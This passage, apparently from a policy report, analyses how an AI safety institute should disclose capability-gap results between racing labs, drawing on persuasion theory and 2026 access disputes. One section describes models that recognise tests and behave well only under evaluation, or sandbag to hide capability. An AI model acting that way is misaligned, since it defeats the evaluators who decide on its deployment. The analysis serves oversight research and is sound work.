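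Whether a lead is wide depends on how long the safety work would take. A four-month lead is wide if a lab needs six more weeks to finish its checks, but close if it needs six months. If the leading labs see that leads usually last only a few weeks, they may already think a wide gap is unlikely. In the single-lab example, a lab that puts the chance of a wide gap at 20 per cent would hold back in at most 31 per cent of races under the best rule, and in 20 per cent under full disclosure. Information about released models can therefore do little to slow the leaders if they already believe, with good reason, that they are close.

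### What labs can see of internal models

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test or whose developers have published results. An internal model may meet neither condition. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and its table lists one unreleased Google DeepMind system, the AI co-mathematician, without a score. If a lab tests a new model privately for two months before release, which is longer than the median lead, the public ranking could be out of date for the whole of a typical lead.

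Rivals can learn something about a lab's internal models by extending the trend in its past releases, talking to its customers and watching for side effects. Claude Mythos Preview shows how such knowledge can spread. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic announced in April that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that partner organisations had already been using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before the model's release. Some partners knew about the model's abilities before the public did, and a rival could have learned more from the later disclosures.

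But a trend is a poor guide to sudden advances. AISI described the April gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. A lab that judged its rivals by their February releases would have underestimated them. An error of a few months can reverse the apparent order of the labs when leads last weeks, though it may not matter when the gap is a year.

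The table of prior knowledge shows that the choice of disclosure rule matters more when labs know less about the gap between them. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab's estimates are right 90 per cent of the time for released models and 60 per cent for internal ones. Full disclosure gives a 0.5 chance of restraint in both cases. The best disclosure rule could raise that chance by only 0.078 for released models, but by 0.275 for internal ones. An institute that tests unreleased models from several labs has information about the gap that none of them can easily get elsewhere, so its choice of what to reveal can affect their behaviour most.

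The same results are also the most dangerous to leak, because the labs have few other ways to learn that the race is close. An institute that is unsure it can keep its briefings private could still publish a coarse report on internal models, since every lab would see the same report and could learn nothing more by comparing copies. It would have to account for what the labs disclose, because a lab can announce a strong internal result and keep quiet about a weak one.

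## Getting truthful results from labs and models

A lab that can choose which results to publish can usually also choose which to show the institute. The disclosure rules worked out so far assume that the designer knows the capability gap or has a test of known accuracy. But an institute depends on the labs for access to unreleased models, and the labs have reasons to distort what it sees.

### Reasons to look strong and reasons to look weak

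Looking strong brings a lab money and customers. In the simulated market of *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, funders move capital towards developers with high benchmark scores, which makes scoring well more valuable. Looking strong may also discourage competitors. Song and Zhao's *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2018) cites studies of patent races in which firms reveal results to signal their commitment or to make risk-averse rivals drop out.

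A lab benefits from making its model look weak when its obligations depend on the model's capability. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols, and several labs' own policies tie deployment decisions to capability thresholds. A lab whose model appears to fall just short of such a threshold avoids the obligations that come with crossing it.

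In the running example with an accident loss, each lab wants its rival to hold back, so it wants the rival to believe the gap is wide. The leader can encourage this belief by overstating its score, and the follower can do so by understating its own. An institute could not correct the error by averaging their claims, because both claims widen the apparent gap.

### Why silence can be bad news

Suppose a lab can withhold a test result but cannot lie about it. Everyone knows the lab has a score, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lab wants to look as capable as possible. If all labs kept quiet, readers would assume the average score, 0.5, so every lab with a higher score would publish. Readers would then assume that the silent labs averaged 0.25, and every lab above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only a lab with the lowest possible score has nothing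 to gain from publishing. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981. If it worked perfectly, an institute would never need to force a lab to reveal a result.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling stops early if a lab may have no result at all, because a lab with a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test. Let p be the chance that a lab has a result, and t the score below which it keeps quiet. Silence comes from labs without a result, whose average is 0.5, and from labs with a result below t, whose average is t/2. A lab that scores exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so the readers' estimate after silence must equal t:

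t = ((1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2) / ((1 − p) + p × t)

The solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that a lab has a result | Share of results it withholds, starting with the worst | Chance that a silent lab is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | – |

Even a 1 per cent chance that a silent lab has no result to publish lets labs hide the worst 9 per cent of results. An institute can remove this excuse by publishing a list of the models it has tested, without scores. Readers would then know that a silent lab has a result and, if the lab is free to publish it, that it is choosing not to.

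The list works less well if readers don't know which way a lab wants to mislead them. Suppose half of all labs want to look strong, half want to look weak, and nobody can tell them apart. Readers then assume that an undisclosed score is 0.5. Labs that want to look strong hide every score below 0.5, and labs that want to look weak hide every score above it. Half of all results stay hidden, even though every lab has a result.

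Unraveling also requires readers to be suspicious enough when information is withheld. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2021, in which one participant knew a number and could reveal or hide it, and another had to guess it. Participants who knew the number revealed favourable numbers and hid less favourable ones. Many of the others guessed too high when the number was hidden, unless they received repeated feedback.

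Suppose again that every lab in the example has a result, but that a share n of readers are naive and treat silence as an average score. A lab that cares about its readers' average opinion will then withhold every score below n/(1 + n). That is the worst 20 per cent of scores if a quarter of readers are naive, and the worst third if half are. Rival labs employ people to study each other, so they are probably less naive than investors or the public. But a lab publishes the same results for everyone, so when naive investors lead it to withhold a score, its rivals get less information too.

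### When rivals in a research race reveal their progress

Labs choose when to reveal a result as well as whether to reveal it. Song and Zhao model two firms that must first solve a research problem, which may be impossible, and then turn the solution into a product. A firm that solves the problem can publish at once and collect a first prize, but its rival can then use the solution and compete for the second prize. Or it can keep quiet and work on the product alone, at the risk that the rival also solves the problem and shares the first prize. Research on the problem costs money, and either firm can give up at any time without the other seeing it.

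In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm publishes an early success, withholds a later one, and gives up if it has solved nothing after a long time. This pattern comes from what the firms learn while they wait. Suppose they start with even odds that the problem is solvable, and one firm would need two years on average to solve a solvable problem. After a year of failure, a firm that looked only at its own work would put the chance at 0.38. If it also knows that its rival would have published any success, the rival's silence lowers the chance to 0.27. Eventually the firm quits. A rival that succeeds shortly before that point gains by keeping quiet, because it can then have the second stage to itself. Just before the exit point, the gain from secrecy is

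0.5 × (1 − P) × second prize

where P is the chance that the other firm has secretly solved the problem too.

The timing of disclosure differs in other models. Song and Zhao contrast their result with that of Bobtcheff and colleagues. In the latter's model, a solution becomes more valuable as its owner develops it, and researchers hide a result at first and publish it once it is mature. In an earlier model by Choi, no firm can hide a success, so one firm's progress always encourages its rival by showing that the problem is easier than the rival feared.

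The assumption that results mature probably suits frontier AI better than the assumption that a rival will soon quit, because a lab can build its next model on an unpublished advance and the leading labs show little sign of quitting. A test score also reveals much less than a patent. In both models with secrecy, however, a rival's silence is weak evidence that it has made no progress. The models also suggest that if an institute publishes a lab's advance while secrecy is most valuable, the lab has a reason not to show the institute its next one.

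### Warnings that rivals do not believe

Sometimes a lab finds a danger that threatens everyone and wants to share what it knows, but its rivals suspect a trick. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting an approaching catastrophic risk. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

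The model has two main results. The first is a hysteresis trap, named after the tendency of some systems to stay as they are after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it requires too high a level of risk before it will act, and even compelling warnings fail to start joint safety work. The second is that if a lab shows only the evidence that makes a warning look more severe, its rival learns to distrust shared evidence in general.

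A hypothetical example illustrates the loss of trust. Suppose a serious risk exists in 10 per cent of cases. An honest warning system always detects it, but also gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe cases. A rival that receives a warning puts the chance of real danger at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53 per cent. Now suppose the lab, hoping to slow its rival, also exaggerates its evidence to issue a warning in half of the remaining safe cases. Warnings then arrive in 55 per cent of safe cases, and the rival's estimate falls to 17 per cent. If the rival acts only when its estimate exceeds 30 per cent, it now ignores every warning, including the true ones.

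Verification can restore some of this trust. If the rival can detect four in five of the exaggerated warnings, an unchallenged warning raises its estimate to 37 per cent, and the rival acts. The paper similarly concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. An institute with access to both labs could help by repeating the first lab's test on the second lab's model. The paper also assesses whether labs could manipulate existing early warning systems. It proposes a simpler way to score warnings, which it bases on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for AI scheming.

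Even if an institute overcomes disbelief, its warning may not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone expect greater damage from advanced AI. If coming second is worth almost nothing, the pressure to deploy first remains. A lab that trusts its own system more than its rival's may even speed up, because it now has more to fear from the rival's system. In the paper's model, a warning shot helps only if it changes the payoffs, for example by leading governments to impose liability.

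A small improvement in verification can also do harm. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms would prefer to stop if their rival also stops, but each is unsure whether its rival is rational. With little trust, they always race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Detecting a rival's stop slightly faster makes the intermediate case worse, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough for the firms to enforce it on each other.

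### Choosing the best of many scores

Labs can mislead with genuine results by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare the answers of two anonymous models. A few developers could test several variants privately and withdraw the scores they did not like. The study identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

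Chance alone can make the best of many scores look impressive. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will on average be about 10 points above their true level. Picking the highest score in this way could account for most of the 13-point lead in the opening example, where two models scored 71 and 58.

The simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* builds in a similar bias. Each developer's published score is the highest it has achieved so far, so a lucky measurement can raise the score but an unlucky one cannot lower it. An institute can avoid the problem by fixing the number of attempts in advance and publishing the average, or it can at least state the number of attempts.

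Developers also train for the test, a separate problem that keeping the questions secret addresses. In the simulation, doing so narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The authors treat these results as hypotheses for others to check, since they chose much of the simulated market's structure themselves. Outside evaluators have also tried to protect their independence. Since 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, covering access to models, payments that depend on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

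If a lab must meet several standards at once, it may be able to pass even a well-protected test by randomly mixing models that each fail. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* studies a regulator that sells market licences whose value depends on test results. The regulator wants only developers who meet the standard to expect to recover the licence fee. The paper proves that this can work perfectly only if every random mixture of failing models also fails and the set of failing results includes its boundary.

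Suppose safeguards must block at least 60 per cent of dangerous requests in biology and 60 per cent in cyber security. One version of a model blocks 50 per cent in biology and 90 per cent in cyber security, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a lab that sends each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, will block 70 per cent in both fields and pass. The regulator could tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but that would also exclude an honest lab whose single model blocks 70 per cent in each field. The theoretical model also assumes that one developer's outcome does not depend on what the others do, so it leaves out the race between them.

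### Voluntary access and legal duties

An institute that tests the models itself avoids many of these problems, but it must first obtain them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to demand access and relies on the labs' goodwill. In September 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

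On 22 September the two companies launched more models. Politico then reported that the White House had asked the companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called this the second blow to the institute that month. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that a senior American official had defended it by saying "they're American companies".

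The dispute was short, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by the British AI minister. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, the White House and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the report.

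The stated reason for the request was American security, and AISI's publication policy played no reported part in it. But such an outside order gives labs the innocent explanation for not submitting that Dye described. If readers think an order like this prevents submission half the time, a lab that is free to submit can hide the worst 41 per cent of its results by not submitting. If the tests also give the lab confidential feedback worth 0.1 to it on the same scale as the scores, it hides only the worst 32 per cent.

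The disclosure rule itself can also drive labs away. In the single-lab example, the lab gains nothing on average from the 55 per cent rule, so it will refuse to submit a model if doing so costs even a little staff time. Suppose the cost is 0.05. The institute then has to choose a share q of close gaps that satisfies

0.275 − 0.5 × q ≥ 0.05

The largest such share is 45 per cent, and the chance that the lab holds back falls from 0.775 to 0.725. If the cost is above 0.275, even full disclosure will not attract the lab.

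Two labs may be easier to attract, because each benefits from the other's restraint. In the earlier two-lab example with an accident loss, each lab expects a payoff of −2 if neither learns anything, compared with −0.675 under full disclosure and −0.278 under the 72 per cent rule. If the institute needs both models to measure the gap, either lab would lose a lot by refusing. This applies before the labs know their results. A lab that learns it is behind may prefer to withdraw, so it would be better for the institute to secure agreement before a model is ready for testing.

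A legal duty removes a lab's right to refuse and its excuse for silence, but the effect depends on what the duty covers. If a lab has to report only the results it already has, it has a reason not to run a test that might go badly. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by requiring the evaluation itself. A duty to report incidents depends less on which tests the lab chooses, although the lab may still be the first to know of an incident. In October 2026 the Trump administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The British government planned to tighten similar requirements for operators of critical infrastructure, who are not the same group as the labs.

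AISI has chosen to remain a partner of the labs. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph's report, states that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements for frontier developers. De Zoete similarly credits trusted relationships for AISI's access to models that represent large advances. Cooperation may well give testers earlier access and more technical help than a legal minimum would. But a lab that can end the cooperation has some influence over what AISI publishes, especially when a result is bad for the lab. Requiring labs to submit models, and keeping feedback confidential, would reduce that influence while preserving much of the benefit of cooperation.

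### Models that behave differently under test

Access does not guarantee an accurate result, because a capable model may behave differently when it can recognise a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of this problem, neither of which requires the model to be conscious. A model may do what its testers want during a test and behave differently in use, or it may underperform so that it looks less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging.

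In their example, a coding assistant is equally likely to be safe or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in 1 per cent of tasks, whether or not it was being tested, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests, so passing them all would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it could always recognise a test and behave well, passing would leave the odds at 50:50. Even if there were only a 10 per cent chance that a misaligned assistant could do this, the probability of misalignment after 1,000 passes would still be about 9 per cent.

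A low capability score is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models capability and alignment as independent, so in that model, evidence that an AI conceals its capability is not evidence that it is misaligned. Testers then fail to learn its capability exactly when people need to know it to decide whether to halt the AI.

Sandbagging also affects the disclosure rule. Suppose the follower's model underperforms so much that a quarter of close races look wide to the institute. If the institute ignores this and reports 55 per cent of the apparently close races as wide, it ends up reporting 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.55, or 66 per cent, of the truly close races as wide. A lab that understands the error then expects to lose by holding back, so it always races. An institute that knows about the error should report only 40 per cent of the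 apparently close races as wide. This brings the share of truly close races reported as wide back to 55 per cent and restores the 0.775 chance of restraint. If more than 55 per cent of close races look wide, the institute cannot use the test to persuade the lab to hold back.

An institute will seldom know the size of such an error, so it should publish a range with each score and say whether the score is more likely to be too high or too low. AISI did some of this in December 2026, when it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built as its hardest cyberattack test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models' new behaviour suggested that they could do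 more.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other caveats that point the opposite way: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were present, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The score may therefore understate what the models can do and overstate the danger to a well-defended company. The first error matters more in a race, because a leading lab that treats its rival's score as a minimum has to allow for the gap being smaller than the institute measured.

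Even the headline figure needs a definition. The Jakarta Post gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, while Help Net Security gave a median of 15.4 hours. The shorter time may come from a single fast run. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours, so a rival that compared it with the five-hour figure would think the newer model was eight times as fast. Going by the medians, it was less than three times as fast.

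## Making the disclosure rule credible

Accurate test results are of little use if labs do not believe the institute's reports of them. If an institute that wants restraint could report whatever it liked, it would always say "wide", so the lab would ignore the message and race. In the one-lab example, the chance of restraint would then fall from 0.775 under the 55 per cent rule to 0, below the 0.5 that the institute could get by reliably publishing every gap.

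### How much commitment is enough

An institute may follow its rule most of the time without being certain to do so. Let λ be the probability that it follows the written rule. Otherwise, perhaps because a minister has stepped in, it says what suits it, which is always "wide". The lab knows λ but cannot tell whether a particular report followed the rule. If the rule reports a share q of close races as wide, the lab actually hears "wide" in a larger share of them:

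λ × q + (1 − λ)

The lab holds back after hearing "wide" only if this total is at most 0.55, so the rule can allow at most

q = 1 − 0.45/λ

When λ is 0.7, for example, the lab hears "wide" in 30 per cent of close races because the institute has ignored its rule. That leaves 25 percentage points for "wide" reports made under the rule, which the institute follows in 70 per cent of cases. When it follows the rule, it can therefore report 0.25/0.7, or 36 per cent, of close races as wide.

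| Chance λ that the institute follows its rule | Most close races the rule may report as wide | Chance of restraint under that rule | Chance of restraint under the 55 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.775 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 36% | 0.775 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.775 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.775 | 0 |
| Below 0.45 | No rule works | 0 | 0 |

An institute that tightens its rule as λ falls loses nothing until λ reaches 0.45. At that point the written rule requires full disclosure, and the lab hears a false "wide" only when the institute breaks the rule. Below 0.45 even a promise of full disclosure fails, because the lab would hear "wide" in too many close races under any rule. An institute that leaves the 55 per cent rule unchanged gets no restraint if there is even the slightest doubt that it will follow the rule, because that rule has no margin.

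The λ that matters is the one labs believe in. If an institute always follows its rule but labs think it does so only 70 per cent of the time, it has to use the 36 per cent rule, and the chance of restraint is 0.68. The undeserved distrust lowers that chance by about 0.1. An institute also needs more credibility when labs suspect that the race is close. The minimum λ is 0.45 if a lab puts the chance of a wide gap at 50 per cent, 0.63 at 40 per cent and 0.86 at 20 per cent.

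Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study this problem in general. In their main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and orders a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. With some probability, she secretly chooses the report's message herself. The firm can invest 2, 1 or nothing, and it invests 2 only if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least three quarters. If the bank is always independent, a report that is right three times in four produces an average investment of 1.5. If the bank is independent with probability two thirds, the leader's best choice is a report that reveals the state of the economy exactly, and average investment falls to 1.33. With any less independence, it drops to 1, the same as without a report.

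They prove that sudden drops like this can occur, for some prior and some level of credibility, whenever the sender can gain from persuasion. The drops rarely happen at full credibility, so a small doubt about the institute usually won't cause one if the institute adjusts its rule. The firm in their example benefits from a weaker bank, because the stricter report raises its expected profit from 1/4 to 1/3. The lab in the running example does not benefit, because with only two actions its expected payoff is 0 whenever λ is at least 0.45. A lab that could also finish part of its safety work might benefit as the firm does.

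*Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) lets the sender's preferences depend on the state. According to Lipnowski and colleagues' summary, a higher chance of commitment never hurts the sender, and in a standard example of cheap talk, some commitment makes both sides better off than none. An earlier version of their own paper (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2019) lets the chance of interference differ between states and finds that, for messages to a public audience, the sender most wants protection from interference in bad states. For the institute, these are close races, since it would say "wide" in a wide race with or without a rule. Only its conduct in close races affects its credibility, and those are the races in which a minister is most likely to call.

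### What people did in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested these predictions directly in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, the published version of the experiment that Fréchette presented in 2017. They recruited 384 students and made each a sender or a receiver. Each round began with a random draw from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red.

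Before the draw, the sender announced how often they would send each message for each colour. The sender could then secretly revise this plan. The original plan applied with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the group, and the revision applied otherwise. In half the groups, senders could send any message. In the other half, they could only name the correct colour or stay silent. Participants played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

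For groups with free messages, the theory uses the same arithmetic as the λ calculation. A fully committed sender should call half the blue balls red, and one with 80 per cent commitment should plan to do so for only three in eight. Below 50 per cent commitment, messages should be worthless. The table shows how much information senders gave, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly Bayesian receiver would make.

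| Chance that the original plan applies | Free messages, predicted | Free messages, observed | No false messages, predicted | No false messages, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With free messages, the results followed the predicted pattern. Senders with little commitment conveyed nothing, and senders with 80 per cent commitment conveyed about as much as those with full commitment. In the 80 per cent group, the original plans had an average correlation of 0.43 and the revisions only 0.02, so senders mostly abandoned their plans when they could. Receivers also responded sensibly, paying attention to the announced plan when it was sure to apply and largely ignoring it when it applied only a fifth of the time.

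The amounts fit the theory less well, and most of the error came from senders. The working paper, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), sorts the strategies in the 80 per cent group with free messages into four clusters. About 46 per cent of the strategies were close to the theory. In another 30 per cent, the sender planned to say "red" whatever the colour, although the receiver could see this plan and had no reason to believe the message. The paper calls this "commitment blindness". Officials could make the same mistake by writing a rule so favourable to their aims that no lab would act on it.

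Receivers also switched guesses less sharply at the threshold than the theory assumes. Against these receivers, a fully committed sender would have earned the most from a plan with a correlation of 0.60, which means calling about 37 per cent of the blue balls red instead of the half that is optimal in theory. An institute should therefore probably admit to more close races than the theory recommends, even if its commitment is perfect.

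The most surprising result was that banning false messages raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.77. Under full commitment the ban should make no difference, because senders can hide as much by silence as by lying. A ban on false statements may therefore protect readers even when the institute already has a binding rule, though it may also lead the institute to reveal more than it intended. Students playing for $2 are a rough guide to how labs with specialist staff would behave, and the experiment had only one receiver at a time. Other experiments give the theory some support, however. Fréchette and colleagues report that Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov used a simpler task and found that senders came close to the predicted strategy on average, and gained more by choosing information than by offering money.

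### What bank regulators disclose

Bank regulators have had to choose what to reveal about test results for much longer than AI institutes have. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents* (Candogan and Strack, 2021) lists such tests among the applications of persuasion theory and cites Goldstein and Leitner (2018) and Inostroza and Pavan (2018).

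Goldstein and Leitner ask when a regulator should group weak banks with strong ones. Suppose a bank survives only if investors will pay at least 1 for its assets, and half the banks have assets worth 1.2 and half have assets worth 0.7. If the regulator discloses nothing, investors pay the average, 0.95, and every bank fails. If it discloses everything, the strong half survives. It can save more banks by grouping two thirds of the weak ones with all the strong ones. The group's average value is then 1, and 83 per cent of banks survive. If the weak banks' assets were worth 0.85, the overall average would be 1.025, and every bank would survive without disclosure. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger in bad times, just as an institute has more to gain from disclosure when labs already expect a close race.

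Inostroza and Pavan add the danger of a run, in which creditors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. Their regulator plans for the worst equilibrium, assuming that creditors will run whenever a run is possible. Its best announcements lead all creditors to make the same choice, even if they still disagree about the bank's health. Under some conditions, announcing only a pass or fail is enough.

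A regulator must also decide whether to reveal how the test works. The usual argument for secrecy is that it stops banks from gaming the test. Leitner and Williams (2023) find that secrecy can also discourage useful investments, because a bank that does not know how the regulator will judge an asset may avoid it. An AI institute faces a similar choice. It has good reason to keep test questions secret, but a lab that does not know which abilities count as dangerous may drop a harmless one or overlook a harmful one.

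The Federal Reserve has moved towards being more open about its stress tests. Banking associations sued it in December 2024, arguing that the public had too little say in the tests. In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's results over two years to make capital requirements less volatile, and in October it proposed publishing its models and scenarios for comment. In February 2026 it kept the existing capital requirements until 2027 to give itself time to consider the responses. An AI institute that plans to keep its methods secret should expect similar pressure from labs once its results begin to cost them money.

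Bank stress tests are a useful comparison because a public body there also knows things about competing firms that others do not, and the reaction to bad news can do more damage than the weakness itself. But stress tests mainly inform investors, whereas an AI institute's most important readers are the labs it tests, which already know a good deal about themselves. Grouping banks also works partly as insurance, since investors overpay for weak banks and underpay for strong ones, while a lab that holds back in a close race gets no similar compensation.

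Bank regulators can also act on what they find. In 2009 the US Treasury promised capital to large banks that needed it after the stress tests and could not raise it privately. This let the regulator publish bad results with less fear of a bank run. An AI institute cannot offer a lab anything comparable when it announces that a rival is close. It may have more reason than a bank regulator to hold back bad news, and less ability to prove that it is following a rule when it holds news back.

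### Ways to bind an institute

The simplest form of commitment is a publication policy that the institute issues before it tests any model. To be useful, the policy has to cover testing as well as reporting. Suppose the institute promises to publish the result of a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, but can secretly repeat the test until it gets "wide". If the errors are independent, eight attempts will produce at least one "wide" in 57 per cent of close races. A lab that suspects this will ignore the result. Dai and colleagues prove that the designer cannot get its full-commitment payoff in any equilibrium if it could gain from such selection and the recipient is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the designer can run. Labs should therefore be able to confirm how many tests the institute ran.

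Under other conditions, an institute may not need to bind itself. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that a sender who designs its own tests and can withhold the results can still do as well as under full commitment, if it can always run at least one test and the receiver can punish silence. In the running example, racing is such a punishment because the institute never prefers it to restraint. Suppose the institute runs a test that shows only whether the leader is above the 4.5-point pass mark. If it hides a result below the mark, the lab treats the silence as bad news and races, so the institute gains nothing by hiding it. This works only if the institute cannot forge a result.

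A statute can penalize forgery and other departures from the rule. Eilat and Neeman (2022) study costly deception, and a high enough cost has the same effect as full commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages* likewise treats a lack of commitment as a cost of communication and applies the idea to the design of tests. In the one-lab example, a false "wide" gains the institute one race's worth of restraint, so the expected penalty must outweigh that gain for the officials who decide. If only one false report in five comes to light, the penalty must be more than five times the gain. Few legislatures would impose such penalties on civil servants who thought they were preventing an accident.

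Outside auditors raise the chance of discovery, but only if they can see individual results. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies a sender whose audience sees how often each message is used but not how the messages relate to the facts. An institute that followed the 55 per cent rule would report "wide" in 775 of 1,000 races. It could keep that total while calling all 500 close races and only 275 wide ones "wide". It would have a reason to do this if it valued restraint more in close races than in wide ones. A lab that expected the switch would put the chance of a wide gap at 0.355 after hearing "wide", and would race. If the institute valued restraint equally in both, it would gain nothing from the switch, so totals would be enough to keep it to the rule.

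A pass mark is easier to audit than a random rule. An auditor who sees a lead of three points and a report that the lead is above 4.5 has found a violation. Under the random rule, a single report of "wide" in a close race does not prove a violation, because the rule allows that report in 55 per cent of close races. The auditor would need to check the random draw or examine many reports.

Reputation can also discipline an institute that reports repeatedly, if labs eventually learn the truth. *Dynamic cheap talk without feedback* shows that if they do not, and the states are independent from one period to the next, the sender can get away with any deviation that keeps the message frequencies unchanged. Even a long history of reports then only lets labs check how often each message is sent. Best and Quigley instead study a sender whose messages build up a public record of accuracy, and *Certified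 Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) describes this record as affecting the sender's future credibility.

The value of such a record depends on how many reports are still to come. Suppose the institute uses a pass mark, and labs will ignore it forever if they catch it in a false report. A lie gains one race's worth of restraint but, if labs discover it, loses 0.775 of that amount in each later race. If discovery is certain, honesty is the better choice as long as the institute expects at least 1/0.775, or about 1.3, further reports. If labs discover only one lie in ten, the institute must expect about 13 further reports for honesty to be better. Labs have most reason to doubt an institute that thinks a single race will decide who develops the most powerful AI, because it has almost no future reputation to protect.

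Freedom-of-information law can weaken a disclosure rule by revealing what the institute meant to withhold. AISI is part of a British government department, so the law applies to it. There are exemptions for national security and commercial interests, but officials have to weigh them against the public interest in release. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the exact gap will become public before the lab acts, the probability of restraint under the best one-lab rule falls from 0.775 to 0.8 × 0.775 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.72. A release after the race does not reduce restraint, and it helps labs check whether the institute followed its rule.

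Ministers are harder to guard against. They can replace a director, rewrite a policy that has no basis in statute, or announce a result themselves. The American request in September 2026 that companies keep new models from AISI also showed that a foreign government can change what an institute can report. A statute that gives the institute sole control over the timing and wording of its reports would probably raise λ more than a penalty for lying, since it would remove the most likely source of interference. A later parliament could still repeal the statute, but only publicly, so labs would know to revise their estimate of λ.

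### Is strategic withholding manipulation?

Even an institute that keeps its promises chooses what to disclose in order to steer other people's behaviour. Critics can reasonably object that a public body should tell citizens what it knows, and that describing some close races as wide uses readers as a means to policy goals. The usual reply is that a published rule doesn't deceive anyone who reads it. As in the one-lab example, a lab that knows the rule gives a report of "wide" the right weight.

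The reply protects labs much better than it protects the public, because many people will see a headline about the report and never read the rule. Under the 55 per cent rule, a reader who takes "wide" at face value is wrong 35 per cent of the time. Replacing "wide" with a true statement about a pass mark helps only a little, because a reader may still take "above the mark" to mean a comfortable lead.

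Some readers may learn the rule from experience instead. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) model a receiver who never sees the rule but estimates it by tracking how often each message goes with each true state, which is revealed after the message. They prove a limit on how much the sender loses. This limit shrinks as the receiver sees more rounds and as the messages leave the receiver further from indifference between actions, but it can grow with the number of different messages. Their method, when applied to public safety alerts, produced rules with fewer messages and clearer advice.

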